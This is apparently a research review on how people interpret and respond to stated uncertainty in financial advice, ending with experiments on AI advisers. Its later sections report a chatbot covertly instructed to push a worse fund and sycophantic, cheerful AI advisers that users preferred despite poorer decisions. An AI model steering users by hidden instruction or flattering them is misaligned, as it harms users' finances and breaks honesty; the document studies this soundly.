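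In a more realistic test, Beshears and colleagues gave each of 597 US adults $325 in the summer of 2008 to divide among funds holding US stocks, international stocks, bonds and short-term debt. Participants could change their choices at any time and received whatever their portfolio was worth a year later. Before choosing, some saw a chart of one-year returns from 1971 to 2007, others saw one of five-year returns for the same period, and a fifth of participants saw no chart.

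Seeing either chart raised the share invested in stocks by 9 to 11 percentage points. The five-year chart did not lead to more risk-taking overall than the one-year chart. Its estimated effect relative to the one-year chart was slightly negative, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about 2 points. The five-year chart was a milder treatment than Benartzi and Thaler's simulated thirty-year chart, which may partly explain why the results differed from theirs.

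The overall result combined two opposite effects. The five-year chart raised the share invested in US stocks by 4.2 points, in line with Benartzi and Thaler, but reduced the share in international stocks by 6.2 points. In the one-year chart, the best years for international stocks stood out. Over five-year periods, international stocks had a smaller advantage and often returned less than US stocks.

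This result is a good reason to distinguish risk-taking from understanding. Both charts were accurate and covered the same 37 years, but people chose different investments depending on which one they saw. Beshears and colleagues think that the charts changed people's beliefs about future returns, and that some participants had not known how well stocks had done. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the allocations alone whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

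A chart can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The five-year chart had 33 bars because its periods overlapped, but 37 years contain only seven separate five-year periods. A reader who counted the bars might think they were 33 independent results.

Researchers have found a similar pattern in how often people check their returns. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), the investors who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. But when Beshears and colleagues paid half of their participants to view returns weekly and the other half every six months, the two groups held almost identical shares in stocks at the outset. Together, these results don't clearly support having an assistant connected to someone's accounts avoid frequent updates.

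In a 2013 follow-up, the researchers reproduced the original effect of frequent feedback with a gamble that had a one-third chance of gaining 250% and otherwise lost the whole stake. The effect disappeared when they changed the outcomes to a 25% gain or a 10% loss, when they used the historical returns of US stocks, and when participants had to wait weeks to see their results. It therefore occurs in some laboratory conditions but may not carry over to ordinary investing.

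### Experiencing returns and building a distribution

A program can also convey a distribution by drawing possible returns one after another, so the user sees a few good years, some ordinary ones and an occasional heavy loss. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, compared four ways of describing a risky investment: numbers, simulated draws, a chart, and a "risk tool" that combined them. The researchers measured both how much risk participants took and what they remembered about the investment, which allowed understanding to be examined separately from risk-taking.

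*Lay understanding of probability distributions* (Goldstein and Rothschild, 2014) reports that people who used a graphical tool understood the risky investment better than people who received only summary statistics or a fixed chart. Better understanding is stronger evidence for a display than a change in how people allocate their money, because understanding can be checked against a right answer.

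Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2017) concluded in *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* that simulations seem to change how people perceive risk in the short term but not how they invest over longer periods. People who read a description instead needed several rounds of investing to settle at a similar level of risk. An assistant's simulation might therefore help most before a user's first decision, when they have no investing experience.

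Goldstein and Rothschild studied how people express a distribution themselves, rather than how they read one. They showed 619 online participants 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, and asked what another 100 draws from the same source would look like. One group used a simple graphical tool to stack 100 virtual balls above the numbers. Others answered direct questions, such as what the average would be or what value the 90th ball would have if all 100 were lined up in order.

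The task had known correct answers, and people who used the graphical tool were much more accurate than people who answered direct questions. Across seven points of the distribution, their average error was 0.94 units, compared with 2.09 for the direct questions. They were exactly right 49% of the time, compared with 26%. The 80% ranges implied by their stacks contained about 82% of the numbers, while the ranges from direct questions contained 48% to 65%.

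People who seem overconfident when asked for a range may know more than they can express as a range. An assistant could check what a saver has understood by explaining the odds and then asking the saver to place 20 counters on possible values of the fund a year from now. If the saver put none below $100,000, the assistant would know that the saver had not understood its warning about losses, whatever the saver then decided to do.

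This result applies only partly to investing, because the participants had just seen 100 draws from the source they were predicting and so had little doubt about the estimate. A saver can never see 100 draws from next year's market. In three experiments, Soll, Palley and colleagues studied quantities that people knew less about. The distributions people built roughly matched the natural variation but were too narrow, because people did not know how to allow for their own ignorance. A counter exercise could show whether a saver understands that markets vary, but probably not whether they understand that the estimated long-run average may be wrong.

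### How people read a range

A range is more informative than a single value, which can suggest that the forecaster is certain. In Joslyn's example, a forecast of 53 degrees is really the middle of a range such as 49 to 56. But people who see only the ends of a range have to guess how likely each value in between is.

In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) tested these guesses with 200 psychology students, 194 of whom gave usable answers. The students read a fictional town's average annual rainfall and a range for any given year, such as a 95% chance of being within 12 inches of the average. They saw four such statements, with chances of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. All four described almost the same bell-shaped distribution, in which values near the average are much more likely than values near the ends.

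The students then estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86%. After reading the 95% range, 48% of students gave answers that best fitted a flat distribution, as though every value inside the range were equally likely. The figure was 44% for the 90% range, 25% for the 75% range and 16% for the 60% range. Students who read the 95% range as flat underestimated the chance of being within 6 inches of the average by about 20 percentage points.

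The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers inferred each student's distribution from only three answers. They also told students to answer each question in under 20 seconds. A saver with more time might do better, although many people probably read an assistant's reply just as quickly.

In the simple model, the 95% range for the saver's fund after a year is about $75,000 to $153,000. The fund has a 50% chance of ending between $95,000 and $121,000. Someone who assumes that all values in the 95% range are equally likely would put that chance at 32% and would think very bad and very good years are more common than they are.

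Narrower ranges were easier to read correctly, but they leave out more of the bad outcomes. A 60% range for the fund excludes the worst fifth of years, the years a nervous saver most needs to prepare for. An assistant could give two ranges, such as "about half the time between $95,000 and $121,000, and about nineteen times in twenty between $75,000 and $153,000". Rinne and Mazzocco did not test that combination, but it would show the reader that outcomes near the middle are more likely than those near the edges.

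People could also confuse the range of possible returns next year with the margin of error on the average return. The 95% margin of error on the fund's average return runs from about 3% to 11%, which would turn $100,000 into $103,000 to $112,000 after a typical year. A saver who mistook these figures for the range of possible results would wrongly think a loss almost impossible.

Rinne and Mazzocco's students saw only ranges for a future year, so the results do not show how often people confuse these with ranges for a long-run average. An assistant can lower the risk of confusion by saying what each range describes. It might write "next year's balance could be anywhere from $75,000 to $153,000" and, separately, "the long-run average return could be anywhere from 3% to 11%".

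### Readers who struggle with numbers and replies without charts

In Rinne and Mazzocco's experiment, the students with the highest scores on a ten-question maths test did better in some respects but were more likely to treat every value in a range as equally likely. The wide ranges lowered these students' estimates by 7.8 percentage points on average, about twice the error among other students. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a user who is comfortable with figures will interpret a 95% range correctly.

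The form of a question can also make people look less capable than they are. When Goldstein and Rothschild asked participants about balls ranked by value, about 60% of those asked contradicted themselves, for example by giving a lower value for the 90th ball than for the 75th. The graphical tool made such contradictions impossible. Even after the researchers excluded every inconsistent set of answers, the average error in the rest was 26% larger than the error among people who used the graphical tool, none of whom were excluded.

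The tool may have succeeded partly because it used counts. People had to place 100 balls, which is easier to picture than a percentile. Many participants in these studies were students, and in the investment experiment by Beshears and colleagues, 56% had at least a bachelor's degree. The results may therefore understate how much difficulty other people have.

An assistant that can only send text can use counts in place of a chart. Out of 20 imaginary years, the saver ends 2 with less than $85,000, 5 with between $85,000 and $100,000, 11 with between $100,000 and $135,000, and 2 with more than $135,000. These counts show the chance of a loss, some idea of its size, and that moderate results are the most common. They also make it explicit that the reference class is years.

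Spoken replies have to be shorter because the listener must remember each figure, whereas participants in the climate and rainfall experiments could reread a sentence before answering. For the saver, two counts may be enough: "In about 7 out of 20 years like this one, you'd end up with less than you have now. In 2 of those 7, you'd be down by more than $15,000." The assistant could then ask the saver to repeat the odds in their own words. This wording is based on experiments with written text, and speech may bring other problems.

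A definition shown only on a screen helps a listener even less than the IPCC's table helped readers, so any number that matters has to be in the spoken sentence. Whether people understand such numbers is a separate question from whether hearing them lowers their trust in the assistant.

The table compares the main formats. The entries for counts and long-run charts rely partly on the arithmetic of the simple model.

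| Format | Conveys well | Conveys badly |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "unlikely" | Roughly whether the chance is high or low | How small a small chance is |
| A word with a number beside it | The intended chance, for more readers | What a vague event such as "recovery" means |
| A single percentage | The exact chance | What it is a percentage of, and how large a loss could be |
| A count, such as 7 in 20 years like this one | The chance and its reference class | The size of losses, unless the reply adds it |
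| A 90% or 95% range | How far results could reasonably go | That the middle is likelier than the ends |
| A 60% or 75% range | Where most results fall | The worst outcomes |
| A chart of one-year returns | How often single years lose money | How gains build up over decades |
| A chart of long-run returns | How rarely long periods have lost money | Falls along the way and doubt about the average |
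| Simulated draws | How often good and bad results occur | Doubt about the model behind the draws |

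## Experiments on whether people mark down an uncertain adviser

A saver may understand "7 out of 20 years" and still prefer an assistant that promises a recovery. In older experiments, people tended to choose the more confident adviser, which suggests that this is likely. In later experiments, people did not dislike uncertain advice and sometimes followed it more. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in how advisers expressed uncertainty and in how much chance listeners had to check them.

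### Where the confident adviser wins

In Price and Stone's experiments, the two fictional financial advisers always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall. The overconfident adviser gave forecasts about 15 percentage points more extreme, such as an 80% chance where the other gave 65%. Over 24 stocks, each adviser got the direction right 18 times. Wake Forest University reported in 2001 that two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

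The students don't seem to have had any money at stake. They were also choosing between two probabilities, so the experiments can't show whether people would prefer a promise to a probability. It is also unclear whether careful thinkers resist overconfidence. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser, but Palmeira and Heath found that reflective people usually judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert.

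People still preferred confident advisers when they were paid for accuracy. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) paid volunteers for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, the guessers bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each adviser was before buying, but not which weights the adviser favoured.

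According to *Do we prefer confidence or expertise* (2011), more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds, guessers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The increase in precision disappeared when guessers could only decide whether to buy from a single adviser. Competition between advisers therefore seems to have caused it, which is concerning if people compare several assistants and keep the one that sounds most certain.

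### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony and found that an error damaged a witness's credibility badly if the witness had expressed confidence, and much less if the witness had expressed less confidence.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested whether this also happens with advisers when people have a reason to be accurate. 184 people, mostly students, estimated weights from photographs, and better estimates earned them more tickets in a $100 prize draw. Each person received advice from one fictional adviser, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. The adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

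People gave their highest credibility rating, 4.00, to the confident adviser who was always right, and rated the hesitant adviser who was equally accurate 3.67. When advisers were always wrong, people rated the hesitant one 2.84 and the confident one 2.23. How far people moved their estimates towards the advice depended on whether the adviser had been right, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

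A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether they could find out how accurate the adviser was. On average, people who got no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate, compared with 60% for a hesitant adviser's. The confident adviser had this advantage whether right or wrong.

Another group could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, half of what a perfect estimate earned. Of the people with a confident adviser, 35% ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to check their adviser, even though the confident adviser most needed checking. Among people who bought no feedback, those with a confident adviser moved their estimates 83% of the way towards the adviser's, compared with 42% for those with a hesitant one.

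People may have known that following the confident adviser was a risk. Those who got no feedback rated the adviser much less credible than did people who had seen a confident adviser be right, yet they followed the advice just as closely. A survey that asks users whether they trust an assistant could miss this influence.

Feedback about the market is much less clear than feedback in this experiment. An adviser whose 95% confidence was justified would be wrong five times in a row only about once in three million attempts, so participants could easily see that something was wrong. In the simple model, the saver's fund gains over the next year 65% of the time, so most savers who were promised a gain would see one, and many might trust the adviser more as a result.

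Sah and colleagues think differences like these may explain why the overconfident adviser won in Price and Stone's experiments even though the students saw how each stock did. The two advisers made the same number of correct calls, and a gap of 15 points may have been too small for the students to notice the exaggeration.

### Uncertain manner and uncertain content

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated two kinds of uncertainty that earlier studies had often mixed together. An adviser has an uncertain *manner* when they express doubt about themselves, as in "I am not sure, but I think the Chicago Cubs will win." Advice has uncertain *content* when it allows for more than one result, as in "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win." An adviser can give uncertain content in a confident manner.

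The researchers ran 11 studies with 4,806 people. In most of them, participants received advice based on betting markets, then predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned a bonus for being right. They also rated how knowledgeable, competent, credible, trustworthy and persuasive the adviser was, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). The table applies the tested wordings to the saver's fund, but the ratings come from the sports predictions. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's account of the paper, quotes most of the results.

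| Kind of wording | Example for the saver | Rating compared with a plain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | "The fund will be up in a year." | (baseline) |
| Doubt about oneself | "I am not sure, but I think the fund will be up in a year." | Lower |
| "Probably" | "The fund will probably be up in a year." | Lower |
| Confidence as a percentage | "I am 65% confident that the fund will be up in a year." | About the same |
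| "More likely" | "The fund is more likely to be up than down in a year." | No lower |
| A range | "The fund will be worth between $85,000 and $135,000." | No lower |
| A probability of the event | "There is a 65% chance that the fund will be up in a year." | Higher |

Participants marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave probabilities or ranges. They were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice. In later studies, people chose between an adviser who made a plain prediction and one who gave an approximate chance. More than four-fifths chose the one who gave a chance, whichever adviser came second.

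"Probably" was an exception because it lowered the adviser's rating. The lack of a number might explain this, but "more likely" gives no number either and did not lower the rating. This is a good reason to replace "probably" with a figure, but it doesn't show that people dislike every hedge.

People liked uncertain advice more, relative to certain advice, when the stated probability was higher. An assistant might get a better reception for an 89% chance of a gain over ten years than for a 54% chance over one month, even if it states both honestly. This also fits Price and Stone's results, because people can prefer a probability to a flat prediction and still prefer the higher probability when two advisers each give one.

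Users can easily mistake an assistant's doubt about an estimate for doubt about itself. To avoid this, the assistant can express the doubt in the content of its answer rather than in its manner. For example, it can give the long-run average as "3% to 11%" instead of saying "I'm not really sure about the long-run average." The range is also more informative. Gaertig and Simmons did not test these two wordings, but their results favour the range.

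An assistant can also be firmer about some parts of an answer than others. Palmeira and Heath found that when advisers make several predictions, people treat variation in their confidence as a sign of expertise. Advisers could seem more expert by varying their confidence more, even if they lowered it on average. An assistant that is certain about deposit insurance but only 54% confident in its forecast for next month's market might seem more expert because its confidence varies.

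### Adding a range to a best guess

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people acted on advice, which is different from whether they liked the adviser. The 12 studies had 17,615 participants, who earned bonuses for accurately predicting sports scores, COVID-19 deaths in the United States or other people's survey answers. None of the tasks involved personal savings.

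Participants made their own forecast and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose which forecast would determine their bonus.

Adding a range made people follow the advice slightly more in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The typical increase was about 3 percentage points. In the survey task, people chose the adviser 34.8% of the time without a range, 40.6% with a 75% range, and 40.8% with a 95% range. Even with a range, people usually kept their own forecasts, although the model's were more accurate in every study designed to give good advice.

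More persuasive advice is not always better for the recipient. *Reliance*, or how far someone follows advice, is appropriate when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. In one baseball study, the adviser's numbers were random and worse than the participants' own, but adding a range to them still raised the share of choices that went to the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%. Another study compared good and random advice and found no sign that a range increased reliance only on the good advice. An assistant that puts a range around a careless forecast may therefore mislead more people than one that gives the forecast alone.

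Ranges seem to work partly by showing people when their guess is far off. The effect was generally stronger when a participant's first forecast fell outside the range. In the COVID-19 study, people whose forecasts were outside the range moved 56% of the way to the model's forecast, compared with 49% for similar people who saw no range. People whose forecasts were inside it moved 37% of the way, compared with 43% without a range.

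This could be a problem for a hopeful saver who expects the fund to reach $130,000 in a year. That figure is inside the 80% range of $85,000 to $135,000, so the saver might feel vindicated, although the simple model gives only about a 14% chance of ending above $130,000. An assistant could give the chance of reaching the saver's own figure.

The participants did not find out whether their forecasts were right. Some saw how the model had performed on earlier games, and this did not change the effect of the range. Gaertig and Simmons note that people might react differently after following advice themselves and seeing the result fall outside the range.

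### How much uncertainty investors accept

Investors have their own preferences about how wide a forecast's range should be. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) examined 11 years of company earnings forecasts and found that firms with more uncertain earnings were more likely to give a range than a single figure. They then ran three experiments on how investors judge such forecasts.

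The investors liked slightly imprecise forecasts best, and their preference weakened as the ranges grew wider. Du and colleagues explain this as a two-step decision. Investors first ask whether a single figure or a range suits the subject. If a range does, they look for the narrowest one that still seems reasonable, because a narrower range is more informative.

By this account, investors may prefer an assistant that gives an honest range for next year's market to one that gives a single figure, but they could prefer a rival that gives a narrower range. To spot the rival's overconfidence, they would have to know what width is reasonable, and many probably don't. The 80% range for the saver's fund is $50,000 wide, which may look to them like no forecast at all.

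In Gaertig and Simmons's survey task, by contrast, 75% and 95% ranges were equally persuasive. The narrower ranges extended 5 or 6 points either side of the best guess and the wider ones 7 to 10 points, so both may have seemed reasonable. Neither result suggests that an adviser gains much by choosing exactly the right width.

### Trust in published figures

The next two papers measured trust in statistics rather than personal advice. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

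Average trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 when it was given without any uncertainty, 4.31 when it was given with a range and 3.51 when it was given with the vague statement. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the figures fell by 0.21 standard deviations after the vague statement and hardly changed after a range.

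Lower trust can be reasonable. For unemployment, the range showed that the estimate of 1,484,000 was unlikely to be off by more than about 5%. People who read only that it could be "somewhat higher or lower" had to guess the size of the error, and they judged the number much more uncertain. The vague statement may have reduced trust more because it conveyed more uncertainty than the researchers intended.

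Adding only the word "estimated" to a figure did not lower trust, but it also did not make the figure seem less certain. An assistant that puts "an estimated" in front of a forecast might therefore keep a user's trust without conveying that the forecast is uncertain.

van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, in which 1,531 readers of an article about the labour market answered questions. Some saw an unemployment rate of "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They judged the number slightly more uncertain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but did not trust it or the statisticians significantly less.

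These figures described the present or the recent past, so the uncertainty was more like doubt about an estimate than a spread of future outcomes. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to forecasts. In its first survey, between March and May 2020, 10,519 people in 12 countries read a figure for the share of people in their seventies with COVID-19 who needed hospital care. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly lowered trust in the source.

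The second study asked 2,309 UK adults about daily COVID-19 deaths, either in the past week or in the week ahead. The forecast was about 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Across both periods, average trust in the number was 4.12 when it was given without uncertainty, 4.23 with a range and 3.76 with a vague statement of uncertainty. The difference between giving a range and giving no uncertainty was not significant. The pattern was similar for past deaths and forecasts.

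The range may have lowered trust only slightly because people took little notice of it. People who saw the forecast with its range judged it no more uncertain than did people who saw only the best guess of 591, even though the upper value was almost double that guess. Designers who find that a range does not lower trust would still need to check that users understood it.

Kerr and colleagues found that none of the wordings significantly raised trust. They also cite an earlier study in which giving a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range, instead of a single number, lowered people's general trust in scientists. There is good evidence that ranges are usually harmless, but not every study has found this.

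### Why the results differ

People generally mark down advisers who express doubt about themselves or who say something is uncertain without indicating how uncertain. They are much more tolerant of a probability or a range, especially when the event is obviously uncertain. For example, someone who declares that one of two evenly matched teams will win may seem less credible than someone who gives it a 57% chance.

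People may tolerate an uncertain adviser and still not reward the most honest number. When rival advisers both state probabilities, people sometimes choose the one who gives the higher probability, and investors appear to want the narrowest range they can believe. Prompt, clear feedback restrains exaggeration, but retirement forecasts get very little of it.

The researchers also measured different things, and results on one measure may not carry over to another. Price and Stone's students chose whom to hire, van der Bles and colleagues asked about trust, and Gaertig and Simmons's later studies recorded whose forecast people used. In Sah and colleagues' second experiment, for example, people gave a confident adviser cautious ratings but followed the advice closely.

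### Hope, fear and the listener's own money

Advisers can also please people by being optimistic. In *Examining the trade-off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts* (Stavrova and Evans, 2019), 144 Americans imagined owning a small clothing business and hiring two analysts to forecast its sales. One analyst was 80% certain and the other 76%. When the more certain analyst also predicted the larger rise in sales, 5% instead of 1%, people preferred that analyst, with an average of 6.61 on a scale where 5 meant no preference. When the more certain analyst predicted the smaller rise, the average was 5.31, which was not significantly different from no preference.

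The wish for good news therefore cancelled a small advantage in confidence. It also made the more certain analyst seem less warm and less competent, but not less honest. Other participants, who took the role of the analyst, tended to choose methods that gave more optimistic but less reliable forecasts, and they overestimated how much clients preferred optimism to confidence. Human advisers may therefore sacrifice more accuracy than their clients want, and developers could make the same mistake about users.

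None of these experiments studied frightened savers deciding what to do with their own money. In Gaertig and Simmons's later studies, participants could earn at most 25 cents for an accurate forecast, and the business owners in Stavrova and Evans's work were imaginary. The people in Kerr and colleagues' studies were living through a pandemic and may well have been afraid, but they rated published statistics and did not have to act on them.

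A frightened saver might find a promise of recovery more appealing than someone with nothing to lose would, or might find it less believable. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions and may prefer experts who add a clear recommendation to the forecast. If savers are similar, an assistant could give the odds along with firm advice, such as "There's about a one-in-three chance the fund will be lower in a year, so move the $30,000 you need next spring into cash now." To test this, researchers would need to study real savers during a market fall and record both how they rated the reply and whether they sold.

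## Experiments in which an AI gives the advice

Most of the advisers in those experiments gave only a forecast. A chatbot can also argue for its advice, answer objections and adapt its tone to the user, so people may respond to it differently. Researchers have now tested AI advice directly, sometimes on decisions about money.

### A chatbot with a fund to promote

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked online volunteers to choose between two providers of the same imaginary index fund. Each participant put a fixed amount, x, into the fund in each of six periods. Provider A charged 2 units of experimental money per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. The payout was (x − 2) × 0.91 with A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B, each multiplied by the same market growth. A paid more if x was 66 or less,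 and B paid more if x was 67 or more, regardless of market growth.

Each provider had one lower fee, so the better choice was not obvious. Someone who invested 100 units per period lost only about 2% by choosing wrongly. Of 300 people who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better provider.

Other participants had to consult a chatbot before choosing. It ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to promote one provider, picked at random. 87.2% of people chose correctly when it promoted the better provider, compared with 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. The bad advice came from the instruction, since the same model identified the better provider in 99% of 1,000 test cases when the researchers asked it neutrally.

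Even among people who would probably have chosen well by themselves, many followed the bad advice. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did so after the chatbot promoted the wrong provider. Most people sent the chatbot very few messages, most commonly one.

Disclosing a conflict of interest did not significantly change the results compared with the neutral chatbot. In another version, the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's own and told investors that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice. Of these investors, 90.0% chose correctly after good advice and 35.2% after bad advice. Human volunteers whom the researchers paid to promote a provider had less influence, with 80.1% of investors choosing correctly after good advice and 48.8% after bad advice. Professional financial advisers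 had influence closer to the chatbot's, although that group was small.

Users' satisfaction was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. On a five-point scale, users rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 on average when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A company that tracked only satisfaction would see that users were fairly happy with the worse advice, but not that it had cost many of them money.

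One provider was better in every possible market, so the chatbot never had to say how uncertain it was. The experiment therefore shows how easily a chatbot can steer people's financial choices, but not how people respond when a chatbot states the odds honestly. A worried saver still faces a similar risk, because a company could train its assistant to keep users happy, and the saver could not easily tell how this had changed the advice.

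### Correcting a belief or only discussing it

Steering can also help users who start with a mistaken belief. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three preregistered studies of common financial misconceptions, such as the idea that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy. Participants rated their agreement with ten such statements from −100 to 100, then explained why they believed the one they rated highest.

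The second study had 721 participants after exclusions, in four groups. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of the opposite view, using arguments from finance professors. Another talked to a chatbot instructed to discuss the belief neutrally and help them reflect. A third only wrote down their reasons, and a fourth defined financial terms, a task unrelated to the belief.

The persuading chatbot lowered agreement by about 49 points compared with the unrelated task. Agreement had averaged about 56 at the start, so this brought people most of the way to neutral. The neutral chatbot did not significantly change the average.

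That average does not show the harmful effect on some people. Ross and colleagues counted a belief as entrenched if it had strengthened by at least 5 points. Beliefs became entrenched in 10.8% of people who did the unrelated task, about 20% of those who wrote down their reasons and 27.6% of those who discussed the belief with the neutral chatbot.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that gave inconsistent answers on these topics. When the researchers asked it about each statement five times, it agreed on average with several of the misconceptions. Some people in the discussion group may therefore have talked to a chatbot that agreed with their mistake, or at least did not question it.

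This result is a reason to be wary of replies that offer only support. Suppose a saver is sure that the market will be back by spring, and the assistant answers, "It makes sense that you feel that way." That reply is closer to agreement than the neutral chatbot's instructions were, so it might entrench the belief in even more people. Ross and colleagues did not test a supportive chatbot. Newer models may also recognise misconceptions more reliably and object to them without being told to, so the 27.6% figure is a poor estimate for current assistants. But entrenchment also rose among people who wrote down their reasons without any chatbot, so GPT-4o's weaknesses can't be the whole explanation.

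The 49-point figure is also uncertain. The researchers excluded people who had exchanged fewer than three relevant messages with the chatbot, but only from the persuasion group, and those people may have been the hardest to persuade. Even if the 41 people excluded this way had changed no more than the group with the unrelated task, the effect would have been about 38 points. In the first study, the correction lasted at least ten days among people who returned for a follow-up. All three studies measured people's stated beliefs and did not measure what they did with their money.

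The third study varied how sophisticated the arguments were. Agreement fell by about 54 points when the arguments matched the participant's knowledge of finance, but by only about 26 points when they were well below it. Participants found the simpler arguments less convincing and the chatbot that made them less competent. The comparison is weak because exclusions removed 56% of the first group but only 20% of the second. The result is still a reason not to give a knowledgeable saver a reassuring reply in childlike language.

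An assistant can't apply this persuasion method directly to forecasts. The chatbot argued for the opposite of each misconception, which made sense because experts consider the statements wrong. But if a saver is certain that the market will recover by spring, claiming that it won't is just as unjustified. The assistant needs to correct the saver's certainty, for example by giving the odds of a gain by then.

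### Users prefer the cheerful adviser

In the experiments on misconceptions, the researchers chose whether the chatbot would challenge people, but in ordinary use people can choose the assistant they like best. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI advisers with different personalities, both running on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers told one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be reserved, conscientious and more anxious.

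The 31 university participants played investors described in written profiles. Each participant discussed four stocks with each of the two advisers, then ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them. The researchers compared these rankings with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and averages 0 when people rank at random.

Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one to help choose a stock (5.5 compared with 4.9 out of 7). But their rankings were further from the expert's after they talked to the extroverted adviser, with an average correlation of 0.12 compared with 0.26. People whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well also reported more emotional trust in the extroverted one.

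The preference for the extroverted adviser is better established than the claim that it gave worse advice. With only four stocks and 31 people, the 0.14 gap between the correlations is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The advisers' language clearly differed, however. The extroverted one used more positive words and tended to overlook serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words and gave a more balanced view.

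A companion study with 29 people suggests that users also struggle to notice when an adviser has misunderstood them. Giving the adviser a summary of the investor's preferences raised participants' average correlation with the expert from 0.11 to 0.31. When the adviser had captured half of the preferences or fewer, the correlation was −0.23, so people tended to favour the less suitable stocks. Participants rated the advisers with and without the summary about equally on almost every question, though they thought the one with the summary supplied more of the knowledge they needed.

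The best evidence that users prefer comforting answers comes from conversations about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a less agreeable one in two experiments. People who had used the sycophantic model rated its responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

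One possible reason is that the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. A reply to a saver could be similarly one-sided if it described past recoveries but not how long some of them took. The extroverted investment adviser seems to have left out this kind of information. Cheng and colleagues argue that anyone may be susceptible, not just vulnerable or inexperienced users. But people reported only what they intended to do, so the results do not show how often they would have gone back.

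### Do uncertainty messages improve reliance or only reduce it?

If users prefer agreeable assistants, a developer might add warnings to stop them from relying on the answers too much. But a warning can reduce reliance without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and its users accept everything. If a warning makes them reject 30% of the answers at random, they would reject 6 wrong answers but also 24 right ones. To show that a warning helps, researchers have to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately.

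*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports two findings from an influential early experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024). People relied less on a model's wrong answers when the model opened with that phrase, and a more impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective. In the sports experiments, people gave human advisers lower ratings for expressing this kind of self-doubt, so an assistant that says "I'm not sure" may lose some approval even when the phrase protects the user from a mistake.

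An answer's opening phrase can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". At 4%, people would reject nearly every right answer along with the wrong ones, so the first phrase would be useful only if the model kept it for answers that were probably wrong.

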